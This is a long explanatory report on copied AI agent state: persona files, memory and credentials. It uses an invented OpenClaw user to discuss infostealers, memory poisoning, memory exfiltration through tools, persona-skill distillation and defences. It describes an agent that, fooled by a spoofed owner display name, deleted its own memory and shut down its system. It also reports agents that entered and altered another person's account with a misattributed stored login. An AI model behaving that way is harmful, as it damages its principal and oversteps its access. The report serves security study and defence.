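# Stolen AI agents: identity, impersonation and recovery when memory, persona and credentials are copied

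## What an AI agent is made of and where its parts are stored

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools, keep memory and act over time for a person or organisation, called its principal. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent may sort a mailbox overnight, chase an unpaid bill a week later and, after several months, still have a record of what its principal decided about a difficult client.

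Two agents running on the same model can behave quite differently, mostly because their stored data differs. This data is the agent state: a description of the agent's character and rules, notes from earlier sessions, settings, and the keys to its principal's accounts. Many agents keep their state in ordinary files, and anyone who copies the files can start a second agent with the same knowledge and access to the same accounts. Copying the state without permission is state theft. The principal usually still has all her files afterward, so nothing seems to be missing. The deployment that the principal set up and runs is called the original, and a running agent that someone else has started from the copied state is called a clone.

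In this invented example, Maya is a freelance translator whose agent runs on a computer in her study. It reads her mail, sends her invoices and holds an account on a translation marketplace, with 300 completed jobs and an average rating of 4.9. Her payment service limits the agent's spending to $1,000 per calendar day. The agent gets into these services with access tokens that last one hour, and it renews them with a refresh token that lasts 30 days. At 02:00 on a Monday, malware on the computer copies the agent's files and sends them to a thief. Maya finds out at 09:00 on Wednesday, 55 hours later.

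### The model and the harness

The model takes in text and produces text. It stores nothing about Maya between requests, so each request must include any information about her that it needs. Maya's model runs on the servers of the company that made it. Only that company can alter it, though Maya can switch to a different model. A thief has no reason to copy the model, since he can rent it too, or use it at Maya's expense if he has her API key.

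The harness is the software that runs the model, feeds it context and carries out its tool calls. Maya uses OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people host themselves. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares such programs to an operating system because a "gateway" process runs continuously, loads add-ons, schedules tasks, passes tool calls to outside services and saves state between sessions. OpenClaw is public, so a thief can install it as Maya did.

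*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) treats the model, the harness and the host machine as replaceable, and the agent's identity record, memory and code as the data that persists.

### The files on Maya's disk

OpenClaw keeps nearly all of an agent's state under one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Simplified, the layout looks like this:

```
~/.openclaw/
  openclaw.json              configuration, often with tokens
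  identity/device.json       the device's key pair (older releases)
  state/openclaw.sqlite      access and refresh tokens, paired devices
  credentials/               logins for chat services such as WhatsApp
  agents/<agentId>/agent/
    openclaw-agent.sqlite    model logins, session transcripts
  workspace/
    SOUL.md                  persona, tone, boundaries
    AGENTS.md                operating instructions
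    USER.md                  facts about the principal
    MEMORY.md                curated long-term memory
    memory/                  one file of notes per day
```

A theft in February 2026 took five of these files (openclaw.json, device.json, soul.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md), according to the security company Hudson Rock. The stolen openclaw.json contained a gateway token, a secret that lets a client connect to the running agent. The stolen device.json contained the private key that identifies the user's device. According to OpenClaw's *State, session, and plugin repairs*, the gateway in current releases imports that key at startup and stores it in a different file, the database state/openclaw.sqlite.

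SOUL.md and AGENTS.md together serve as a persona file, the stored instructions that set an agent's character, rules and role. The harness loads both at the start of every session, according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*. Maya can change them in any text editor, and the agent can change them too. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starting text for a new agent, includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request to tell the user about any edit. The Hermes agent also has its own SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, described in Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* lists the same files for a version of OpenClaw that runs inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

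Long-term memory, the records that an agent keeps between sessions and reads back later, is also plain text. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says that there is "no hidden state" and that the model remembers only what the harness saves to disk. Maya can dictate a note ("remember that this client pays late"), but the agent writes most of the memory itself, adding observations to a daily file as it works. Before the harness summarises a conversation that has grown too long, it runs a silent turn that reminds the model to save anything important. A background process called "dreaming" then scores the daily notes and moves the ones that come up often enough into MEMORY.md. After a year, the folder may hold clients' names, rates and quarrels that Maya has forgotten mentioning. The transcripts in the agent's database can hold even more, including private messages and passwords that someone pasted into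 a chat.

These files have very little protection. Niu and colleagues say that agents' memory files lack protections that an ordinary file system offers, including access control and integrity checks. OpenClaw has since added a partial integrity check. It records where a memory file's last tracked write came from and doesn't automatically load files with an untrusted origin into context. This helps against tampering but doesn't stop someone from reading the memory.

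These files also cannot restrain a clone. The OpenClaw developers write, "Memory can preserve approval context, but it does not enforce policy." If Maya had written her spending limit into AGENTS.md, the original agent would keep to it only when the model followed the instruction, and a thief could delete the line from his copy. The payment service enforces the limit instead, so it applies to both agents.

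Copying the whole agent takes no special skill. OpenClaw's instructions for moving to a new machine are to copy the state directory and the workspace, which carries over settings, logins, conversation history and memory. A backup command packs the same material into a single archive. A thief can follow the same steps as the owner. The developers recommend full-disk encryption and file permissions that shut out other users of the computer, but malicious software running under Maya's own account can read whatever she can. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* says, "Treat disk access as the trust boundary". There may also be a second copy, because the developers advise owners to back up the workspace to a private online repository, which has its own login.

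### Memory on a provider's servers

Not every assistant works from files that its user can open. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes workspace files from two other ways of storing memory. In one, the harness manages its own memory folder outside the user's normal workspace, as the coding agent Claude Code does. In the other, a hosted chat product stores facts and preferences about the user on its own platform.

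If Maya used a hosted product, the software that swept her disk on Monday would find no MEMORY.md. It might find a browser cookie that keeps her logged in, which the thief could use to open her account and read the memories there. But he would have to go through the provider, which can end the session and may have a log of it. With files, he only has to copy them once. Neither arrangement helps once he has read the text. Maya also has less control over hosted memories, since the provider can change or delete them. Gadgil and colleagues note that the platform can centrally patch memory that the harness manages, but users can't inspect that memory as they can workspace files.

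### Tokens and keys

A bearer token is a secret that gives access to whoever presents it. The service checks whether the token is valid, and it is equally valid whether it is sent from Maya's study or the thief's server. The API key a harness uses to pay for a model is typically a bearer token, and many such keys work until someone revokes them.

A bound credential works only together with a private key. OpenClaw uses this mechanism when a phone or second computer connects to its gateway. When the device first pairs, the gateway issues it a token. At each later connection, the gateway sends a new random value, called a nonce. The device uses its private key to sign a message containing the nonce, the token and the device's identity, and the gateway checks the signature. A thief who has only the token can't produce this signature, and replaying an old one fails because the nonce has changed.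 OpenClaw exempts a few trusted connections from presenting a device identity.

All of this depends on where the private key is stored. The victim Hudson Rock described had it in device.json, so the thief could sign as that device. A security chip is a better place because it signs on request and never releases the key. Malicious software running on Maya's computer could still request signatures from the chip, but the thief could not copy the key and use it on his own computer.

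Many online services also limit the damage from a leak by issuing tokens that expire quickly. Under OAuth, a common standard that lets a program use an account without the password, Maya logs in once and approves the agent's access. The service then issues an access token, which the agent sends with every request, and a refresh token. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the service's login server and receives a new access token. An access token that leaks without the refresh token, for example through a log file, works for at most an hour.

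Maya's thief has both the access tokens and the refresh tokens for her connected services, because OpenClaw stores them in the same database, state/openclaw.sqlite. The access token he copied at 02:00 stops working by 03:00 at the latest, but he can use the refresh token to get new ones until its 30 days run out or Maya revokes it, which makes services stop accepting it.

The way services renew tokens can help Maya notice a clone. Services commonly issue a new refresh token at each renewal, and some then cancel the old one. OpenClaw's documentation describes a common symptom, in which a person logs in to the same account from two programs and one of them later gets "logged out" for no obvious reason. An original and a clone that share a refresh token would conflict in the same way, and OpenClaw's repair tool would report that Maya has to sign in again, though she might take that for a glitch.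 If a service leaves the old token valid, both copies can keep renewing and she sees no error.

OpenClaw lets owners move some secrets out of these files by replacing a credential in the configuration with a reference to a secret stored elsewhere. This is optional for each credential, and plaintext still works. OpenClaw's *SecretRef credential surface* excludes the tokens that matter most here, which are OAuth refresh tokens and other credentials that change automatically.

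It is also easy to revoke the wrong credential. A new device can join an OpenClaw gateway with a single-use setup token that expires after ten minutes, and receives a lasting credential in exchange. OpenClaw's *Node pairing* warns that revoking the setup link does not remove a device that has already joined.

### Accounts and the principal

Maya's marketplace account is stored on the marketplace's servers. Her 300 jobs and 4.9 rating are entries in a database that the marketplace controls and clients add to with each review. The thief cannot copy the account or its entries, but he has a token that opens the account, so the clone and the original both act through it and add to the same record. The same is true of her mailbox and payment account.

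The principal is the only part that isn't stored on a computer. Maya chose the model, wrote the first rules and approved each login, and she can do these things again. But the files contain a lot about her, and USER.md alone lists her preferences, relationships and current projects. She can get new tokens by Wednesday afternoon, but the thief will still know what her clients pay.

| Part | Where it usually sits | Who can change it | Can a thief copy it? | After a leak |
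|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider's servers | The provider; the principal can switch to another | No need, he can rent the same one | Nothing secret to replace |
| Harness | Principal's machine, from public code | Its developers; the principal | Yes, and legally | Nothing secret to replace |
| Persona file (SOUL.md, AGENTS.md) | Workspace folder | The principal and the agent | Yes | **Cannot be made secret again**; a rewrite changes only the original |
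| Long-term memory and transcripts | Workspace folder and agent database, or a provider's servers | The agent, the principal, background processes; the provider if hosted | Yes | **Cannot be made secret again** |
| Access token | State database | The service that issues it | Yes | **Replaceable**; Maya's expire within an hour |
| Refresh token | State database | The service that issues it | Yes | **Replaceable**; Maya's works for up to 30 days unless she revokes it |
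| Device private key | device.json, now the state database; ideally a security chip | The principal, by pairing the device again | Yes from a file, no from a chip | **Replaceable** with a new key and a new pairing |
| Accounts with other services | Those services' servers | The services; clients, through reviews | No, but a stolen token opens them | Maya keeps the account and **replaces the tokens**; the clone's actions stay on the record |
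| Principal | Not stored; facts about her in USER.md and memory | Not applicable | Only the facts | The facts **cannot be made secret again** |

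## Theft of agent state, and how it differs from poisoning, hijacking and spoofing

State theft, the unauthorised copying of agent state, is complete as soon as the copy leaves the owner's control, even if the thief never starts a clone. He could keep Maya's files for months before starting one, or sell them. In computer security terms, the copying breaches confidentiality, because someone has read data he had no right to read, but not integrity, because the files still contain what Maya and her agent put there.

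A theft can be partial. Maya's thief got both MEMORY.md and the tokens, but if he had taken only the file, he could have started an agent that knew her clients but couldn't open her mailbox. He could have opened the mailbox with the tokens alone, but his agent would have started out knowing nothing about her.

### Other attacks on agents

Several other attacks can cause the same damage, such as a payment Maya never approved, but they leave her with different things to repair.

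| Attack | What the attacker does | What happens to the original | What ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| State theft | Copies the agent's persona, memory, configuration and credentials | Nothing | Revocation ends the access; nothing takes back the memory |
| Memory poisoning | Plants false entries in the agent's memory | It keeps working, from false information | Removing the entries |
| Hijacking | Makes the running agent carry out his commands | It works for the attacker | Stopping the agent, or cutting off the source of the commands |
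| Spoofing the owner | Poses as the owner when talking to the agent | It obeys the wrong person | A reliable check of who is giving the orders |
| Theft of model weights | Copies the trained model | Nothing | Nothing, but the model holds none of the owner's files |
| Password leak | Logs in to an account | Nothing | A new password and an end to open sessions |

A poisoner writes to an agent's memory and may never read it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a single email could make an agent store a false memory, not tell the user, and act on it in a later session. All three happened in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK running Sonnet 4.6. If such an email made Maya's agent store a false billing address for a client, she could delete the entry or restore last week's files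 once she noticed. After a theft, her files would still be correct, and restoring them would not affect the thief's copy.

Some malware combines theft with poisoning. The security company Tenable analysed a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which steals tokens and rewrites the configuration files that give AI coding assistants their instructions. One of its modules searches the home directory for those files by the name of each tool. A victim has to replace the tokens and check every instruction file.

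Hijacking works only while the original agent is running. If Maya shuts down her computer, a hijacker loses her agent, but a clone keeps running on the thief's machine. In one hijacking case, the security company Field Effect found that a Cursor coding agent on a Mac had downloaded and run the AMOS Stealer malware. The agent executed all the malicious commands itself, which made the attack much harder to spot, because coding agents routinely download scripts and read many files in quick succession.

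Someone can spoof an agent's owner without the agent's files or any malware. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, command-line access and a shared Discord server. In Case Study 8, a researcher impersonated Chris, the owner of an agent named Ash, by changing their Discord display name to "Chris". In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID was still the same and refused to cooperate.

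The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange or its suspicions, and it judged who was speaking mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation. It complied with the researcher's requests to shut down the system and delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher was also able to change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

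This single success doesn't show how often such spoofing works. Several researchers had already tried to spoof the owner and failed. The team had also ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people out of an agent's chat channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's instructions as a partial fix, but this only helps on Discord. What happened to Chris was nearly the reverse of state theft, because he lost his agent's files and the attacker gained control of the agent without needing a copy. A strict check of the owner's identity would have protected Chris, but it would not help Maya because her thief doesn't need to persuade the original agent of anything.

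Theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces, mostly hurts the model's maker, because someone who copies them can run the model without paying for it. The weights don't include Maya's notes or tokens, which sit on her own disk. All users also share the harness, so a leak of its code doesn't expose any particular user's memory. On 31 March 2026, according to the security company Trend Micro, a packaging error at Anthropic exposed a 59.8 MB source map for Claude Code, a file that lets readers reconstruct the harness's source code. By the next day, criminals were offering fake copies of the leaked code that installed data-stealing malware, so people looking for the code could have their own agent state stolen.

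An ordinary credential leak comes closest to state theft. Arntz (2026), in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense*, described Anthropic's warning to some users that criminals had copied login sessions from their browsers and were using up the capacity they had paid for. Anthropic told the victims they might have seen their usage limit refill and then drain while they were away. It signed out the affected sessions, removed the saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. If the thief hadn't read any of the victim's conversations, signing him out would put the victim back almost where she started.

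### The OpenClaw theft of February 2026

The theft that Hudson Rock reported took place on 13 February 2026, according to Paubox's *First infostealer malware caught stealing OpenClaw AI agent credentials*, which cites the news site BleepingComputer. An infostealer, a program that searches a computer for valuable data and sends it to a criminal, copied files from an OpenClaw user's configuration directory. Hudson Rock examined what each file would allow a thief to do.

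The openclaw.json file contained the gateway token, the victim's email address and the location of the workspace. With the token, an attacker could connect to the agent remotely if its network port was open to the internet, or impersonate the victim's client in requests to the gateway. Connecting to the running agent would be hijacking, so the stolen file can be used for that attack as well as for theft of the agent's state. Open ports were common at the time. The Hacker News, a security news site, cited a SecurityScorecard analysis that found hundreds of thousands of exposed OpenClaw instances.

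Hudson Rock considered device.json, which contained a private key, perhaps the most serious loss. An attacker could use the key to sign as the victim's device and pass checks that admit only trusted devices, and might also gain access to encrypted logs and paired cloud services.

The other files, soul.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, don't give access to anything by themselves. The stolen soul.md contained an instruction for the agent to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading, organising and learning. Hudson Rock inferred from this line that the memory files probably contained daily logs of the user's activities, private messages and upcoming calendar events. This is plausible given how OpenClaw stores its memory, but Hudson Rock quoted nothing from the memory files to confirm it.

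The infostealer had no component written for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf program criminals have used since 2018. Paubox says it found the files through a general search for files and directories containing keywords such as "token" and "private key". Hudson Rock also describes a broad sweep, but gives .openclaw as an example of the directory names it looked for, which would mean that someone had already added OpenClaw to its search list.

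Hudson Rock used its own AI system, Enki, to work out how an attacker might combine the tokens, keys and personal details in the stolen files to take complete control of the victim's digital identity. Hudson Rock didn't report that anyone had logged in with the stolen tokens, sent a message as the victim or started a clone.

### Malware with rules for agents' files

Hudson Rock expected malware developers to write dedicated modules for agents' files, as they had for Chrome and Telegram, and something close to this soon happened for coding agents. In *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, Rubín analysed the collection rules of recent infostealers for the security company Gen. Amatera's rules cover data from the coding agents Cline and Continue, and Remus's rules cover Claude, Cursor and OpenCode. Over three months, Gen detected these two programs among tens of thousands of its Windows users,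 though a detection does not mean that data was stolen. A newer infostealer, CallbackBeaver, has added Cursor and Claude to its targets, and Gen saw more than 5,000 samples of it in 30 days.

Making an infostealer target an agent can be very easy. Many infostealers download their list of folders and file types from the operator's server. An operator who learns where an agent keeps its data can add that path to the list, and infostealers already running on victims' computers will start collecting that data. Some agents' files need extra work to decode, though OpenClaw's plain-text memory would not.

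Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reported a similar change in October. The security company Symantec found that new versions of the Aoki infostealer take configuration files and cookies from Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex, and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and other assistants. Earlier versions targeted browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, but not AI tools.

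On 23 September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of MemOS, an open-source memory framework for agents, including its OpenClaw plug-in. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, found that the packages installed a program that sent developers' secrets to the attackers. 林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, a Chinese-language news report, explained that the program ran when the agent started and each time it recalled a memory, when it also received the text of the user's current prompt. Although the program ran inside the agent's memory system, its listed targets were ordinary developer secrets, with up to 13 kinds of credential including GitHub tokens, Amazon cloud keys and payment keys.

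Neither Rubín nor Coker lists OpenClaw among the targets, and no public report documents an infostealer module built to read OpenClaw's persona and memory files. None of these sources describes a criminal starting a clone, only more ordinary uses. Symantec's researchers compared a stolen AI key to payment card data because a criminal can sell it or run up usage on the victim's account. They added that, unlike a card, the key may also give the criminal a way into the rest of a developer's systems.

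### Memory taken through the agent's own tools

A thief who wants only an agent's memory may not need access to the disk. When an agent calls an outside service, it may include remembered facts in the request. For instance, an agent booking a medical appointment might pass on a health condition that its user mentioned months ago. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the operator of a malicious service could exploit this to collect the agent's memories of its user.

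The test agent held 200 records. The service collected 160 of them (80.0%) when the user's requests triggered it as often as the attacker needed, and 47.0% when they triggered it only 20 times. The best older technique that the team adapted for comparison collected 30.0% from the same agent with unlimited triggers. The new attack's rate was 80.0% with GPT-5-mini, 75.5% with Gemini-2.5-pro and 69.0% with Deepseek-chat. A memory system that filters and summarises what it retrieves reduced the rate to 55.0%.

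These results matter for hosted memory, which a sweep of Maya's disk would miss. The request comes from the user's own agent, which is entitled to read the memory, so keeping each customer's memory separate, as providers do, doesn't stop the attack. Gao and colleagues ran their tests on an agent they had built, so the rates for commercial products may be quite different. The attack yields only memories, not the persona file or the tokens, so a clone started from them would have no access to the victim's accounts.

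### Is state theft a distinct harm?

The argument for treating state theft as a distinct harm has four premises: the stolen parts work together, the owner may notice nothing, memory cannot be reissued, and the stolen agent can act. A sceptic could reply that state theft is only credential theft plus a data breach, both of which security teams know how to deal with. Rubín's findings give this objection some support, since they involve no new way of breaking into a device and no flaw in any model or agent.

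Stealing an agent's tokens, memory and instructions together gives a thief a real advantage over older kinds of theft, but the difference is one of degree. The tokens open Maya's mailbox, the memory identifies the client who pays without asking questions, and AGENTS.md may describe how her invoices normally go out. Rubín describes the same combination in coding agents, whose files can hold both an account login and the information needed to see what is valuable in the account. But a thief with only Maya's mailbox password would also get both access and information, because years of correspondence describe her clients in detail. Infostealers were also collecting passwords, cookies and wallets in a single sweep before agents existed. The agent's files mainly save the thief work, because the agent has already read the mail, picked out what mattered and written it up in a few pages stored close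 to the tokens. Rubín estimates that a transcript could spare an attacker days of reconnaissance.

Like anyone whose password is copied, Maya still has the original and may notice nothing. Misuse often leaves traces in both cases. The Claude users could see their allowance draining, and if a clone shares a refresh token with the original agent, one of them may be logged out.

Because an agent works unattended, someone who steals its state has more cover than someone who steals the password of a person without an agent. Maya knows she didn't write an email at 03:00, but her agent might have, so an unfamiliar message in her sent folder wouldn't alarm her, even if a clone had sent it. Field Effect ran into a similar problem when malicious commands resembled a coding agent's usual work. A service's login records may show an unfamiliar address, but Maya would need a reason to look.

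Stolen memory can't be reissued, but neither can a medical record or a private letter, so this distinguishes memory theft only from password theft. Even ordinary login tokens can contain lasting personal data. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reported on 7 GB of data stolen from 5,871 infected machines and examined by the identity company Okta. The data contained 44,791 login tokens in a common format, 17.7% of which included a name, phone number, email address or similar detail in readable text. Jeremy Kirk of Okta pointed out that such information doesn't expire. An agent's memory contains far more of it, but the harm is of the same kind as in other data breaches. Some of the memory will lose its value as Maya changes her rates and finishes her current jobs, though a note about a client's divorce will stay sensitive for years.

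The idea that stolen agent state can act sounds the most novel. Unlike a stolen diary, the state can answer mail once it is loaded into a harness. Shapira and colleagues explain that OpenClaw, by default, wakes an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If Maya keeps a checklist there and the thief copies it with the rest, his clone could start on her errands within half an hour, without instructions from him.

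However, the model does the acting, and a thief can give a model any stolen data without using the victim's own agent. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude to analyse infostealer logs and profile the victims. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* covers malware that has the model rank a victim's assets by value. A clone may also show little initiative. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely set up tasks for themselves and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The stolen files do add the agent's habits, such as how it greets clients, when it sends reminders and what it does without asking. A thief with only stolen mail would have to reconstruct them.

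The sceptic is therefore right that each ingredient occurs in older crimes, and a capable thief could assemble much the same thing from a stolen mailbox and a rented model. The stronger reason to treat theft of agent state as a separate category is what the owner has to do afterwards. After credential theft, new credentials solve most of the problem. After a data breach, the thief has the owner's data but no access to her accounts, and she can warn people. Maya has to deal with a second agent that has both her data and her credentials, and the usual ways of telling an intruder from the real user work badly against it. A service that doubts a login may ask for a fact that only the real user should know, and the clone may have that fact in MEMORY.md.

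Revoking the agent's credentials on Wednesday would shut the clone out of Maya's mailbox and payment account. The clone could still write to her clients from a new address that afternoon, mention the right jobs and prices, and claim that Maya's agent has had to change its email address.

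## Impersonating the person the agent works for

An editor who hires Maya gets an email asking him to pay her latest invoice into a new bank account. He might believe it because it comes from her usual address, names the right book and fee, or sounds like her, and the thief needs different stolen data for each of these.

With the mailbox token, the clone can reply from Maya's own account, in the same thread as her earlier emails, and the mail service authenticates it as Maya. It can get details such as the title, the fee and perhaps the editor's habit of paying on Fridays from MEMORY.md, the daily notes and the transcripts. Maya's style is harder to find in the files, because SOUL.md describes how her agent should write, not how she does. The thief can learn her style from what she typed to the agent in the transcripts, and from her sent mail while the token works. If the agent writes most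 of her emails, though, the editor may know only the agent's style, so SOUL.md would also help the thief impersonate her.

Revoking the tokens takes away only the address. (The thief could also pose as her agent to exploit its marketplace rating, which is a separate fraud.)

### Acting as Maya and acting for Maya

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, the internet standard for exchanging one OAuth token for another, distinguish two ways for a program to act on a person's behalf. Under impersonation, the program receives the person's rights within some limits, and the service cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for her. Simplified, the two kinds of token for Maya's mailbox would look like this:

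```
Impersonation                    Delegation
{                                {
  "sub": "maya@example.com",       "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "scope": "send-mail"             "scope": "send-mail",
}                                  "act": { "sub": "mayas-agent" }
                                 }
```

The "sub" field names the person whose rights the token carries, and "act" names the program using them. RFC 8693 doesn't cover logging, but a service that takes names for its log from the token can record only what these fields contain. After the theft, the mail service's log would identify the sender of an email as follows:

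| Real sender | Log under impersonation | Log under delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Maya, in her browser | Maya | Maya |
| The original agent | Maya | Maya, through her agent |
| The clone | Maya | Maya, through her agent |

With impersonation, Maya can't use the names in the log to show that she didn't write the 03:00 email herself. With delegation, she can show that someone used the agent's token, which may matter in a dispute over who is responsible for the email. She can't tell from either log whether the original agent or the clone sent it, because both agents use the same token. To tell them apart, she would need other details, such as the network address each request came from.

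Delegation also lets a service apply different rules to Maya and her agent. A payment service could let Maya change her bank details but refuse the same request from her agent, and therefore from the clone. Under impersonation, any such limit has to be in the token's scope. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server that exchanges tokens doesn't check which program is asking, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for tokens to other services.

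Services have no common way to record the actor. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications contain the building blocks but don't define a consistent way to represent an agent across the usual token formats.

Stolen memory can also supply authentication if it contains a password. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with logins they find in their notes. The agents served several users from one shared memory in a simulated set of apps, with no attacker involved. In a deliberately risky test, the team replaced the user's own login for an app with another person's and presented it as the user's record. Seven agents each entered the other person's account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed something there in 4 to 15. With memories retrieved in the ordinary way, they rarely did so.

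Writing the owner's name into each note prevented almost all of this misuse, but it wouldn't protect Maya. The clone of her agent relies on notes that identify her as the person it works for, so a login labelled "Maya" looks like the right one to use.

### What the memory contains

How much a thief learns depends on how much the agent has kept. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five commercial products with hosted memory: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes ranging from age and address to health and finances. Using free accounts in June and July 2026, they mentioned these attributes in ordinary requests for help, without asking the product to remember anything. Then they deleted the chat history but not the long-term memory, and checked what remained by reading the memory page and asking the product.

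ChatGPT had kept 80.7% of the attributes, Copilot 39.8%, Gemini 33.7% and Claude 31.3%. The average for all five was 48.9%. ChatGPT had kept 91% of the health attributes and every financial one. Claude had kept the least overall but also every financial attribute.

The average rose to 57.6% when the researchers pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this", and Copilot's share rose to 65.1%. Claude, which had stored no identifiers before, now stored half of them, including email addresses, phone numbers and legal names. Maya could trigger this by pasting in a client's email that asks her to remember a phone number.

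The memory page showed users much less than the product had kept. Asking about attributes one at a time recovered, on average, 21.2 percentage points more than the page listed, and Gemini and Copilot listed nothing after the ordinary chats. If Maya used one of these products and a thief got into her account with a stolen cookie, he could learn more by asking than she could see on the page, so she couldn't rely on the page to work out what she had lost. With OpenClaw, she and the thief can at least read the same text in its files.

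Deleting both the chats and the memory reduced disclosure, but 48 hours later all five products still disclosed some attributes. The rates ranged from 2.1% of the time for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT, averaged over both kinds of chat and both ways of asking. A thief also does not always need access to the account. In a separate test, prompts led Gemini to include 59 of the 83 attributes at least once in emails to an outside recipient.

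These figures measure how much the product keeps of what a user reveals, not how much a typical user reveals. The two invented people mentioned everything, but a real user might reveal far less, or far more about one subject.

### Turning chats into an imitation

A thief with Maya's transcripts can have a model condense them into a persona skill instead of loading them all into a clone. A persona skill is a short set of instructions that makes an agent behave like a particular person. In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AntiSkillBench, to measure how much of a person such a skill captures.

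The team started with 50 invented profiles, each covering demographics, background, personality and communication style. For each profile, a model wrote 50 questions the person might ask an AI assistant: 30 general ones, 10 about designing a tool and 10 involving calculations. They extended each question into a conversation with three user turns, which gave 2,500 dialogues and 7,500 user turns. One profile was a television critic from Seattle. She never stated this, but she asked about lecture examples and films with a "gray Seattle mood". The skill made from her chats recorded her profession, a probable attachment to the Pacific Northwest and her habit of starting sentences with "The problem is...".

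The team made skills in three ways. Direct Distill writes the skill from the full chats in one step. Three-stage Distill first extracts the person's attributes, then derives rules for how she behaves in different situations, and then writes the skill from both. Colleague Distill, which the team adapted from an existing tool, first analyses how the person expresses herself, makes decisions and treats others, then turns that analysis into a layered character description.

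Each skill then went through three measurements:

- Skill Coverage is the share of the profile's properties that a judge, itself a language model, finds in the skill.
- Field QA accuracy is the share of fixed questions about the person, such as her age or occupation, that an agent using the skill answers correctly in her place.
- VocabGain measures how far the skill moves an agent's writing towards the person's typical words and phrases.

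The formula for VocabGain is

```
VocabGain = (r_skill - r_none) / (r_profile - r_none)
```

where each *r* is the rate at which those words and phrases appear in the agent's text. The agent writes once with the skill, once with no information about the person and once with her full profile. A score of 0% means that the skill made no difference, and 100% means that it worked as well as the full profile. A negative score means that the skill made the writing less like hers.

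The team tested three agents, using the same model both to write the skill and to act on it. The ranges below cover the three distillation methods.

| Agent | Skill Coverage | Field QA accuracy | VocabGain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 55.2–66.2% | 50.2–56.0% | 19.4–31.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.2–65.3% | 43.2–48.4% | up to 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.2–62.3% | 49.0–52.5% | up to 19.9% |

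The skill captured communication style much better than basic facts about the person. When GPT 5.4 used Three-stage Distill, the skill covered 92.0% of the communication properties but only 19.2% of the demographic ones. VocabGain was 87.7% for communication and 17.6% for personality. The thief also doesn't need many chats. In a smaller test on five profiles, a tenth of the dialogues gave 50.0% coverage, compared with 63.3% for all of them.

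Xiang and colleagues also tried four defences, all of which alter the chats before anyone makes a skill from them.

| Defence | What it does | Result with GPT 5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy sanitisation | Rewrites each user message in neutral words before it enters the history | Skill Coverage fell from 55.2–66.2% to 48.3–51.7% |
| Adversarial obfuscation | Adds false facts about the user after a finished chat | Skill Coverage fell to 52.6–59.0% |
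| Watermark during the chat | Plants a rare habit that should reappear in any skill made from the chats | The judge found it in 98–100% of skills from two methods, but 40% from Colleague Distill |
| Watermark after the chat | Plants the same kind of habit in an extra exchange at the end | The judge found it in 96–98% of skills from two methods, but 30% from Colleague Distill |

Sanitisation worked best on style. With Direct Distill, it cut VocabGain for communication from 87.3% to 6.5%, but personality coverage fell only from 75.7% to 70.0%. Obfuscation sometimes backfired, raising overall VocabGain from 31.3% to 35.1% with Three-stage Distill. The watermark was a short mood note in brackets, such as "(deadline brain today)", which the simulated user added when asking the assistant to check a number. Agents using Colleague Distill skills never reproduced it, though with Claude Haiku 4.5 the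 judge found it in at least 90% of the skills themselves.

Maya would have needed any of these defences in place before Monday. A watermark might later help her prove that someone had built a skill from her chats, but it wouldn't stop that person from using the skill.

No real person took part as a user or a judge, which seriously limits the results. GPT 5.4 judged the skills, including its own, and the team ran each configuration once. The simulated users were probably also easier to imitate than real ones, because the prompts told the model to give them recurring catchphrases and verbal habits. A high VocabGain shows that an agent has picked up those phrases, but not that Maya's editor would mistake the agent for Maya.

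### Imitations judged by people who know the person

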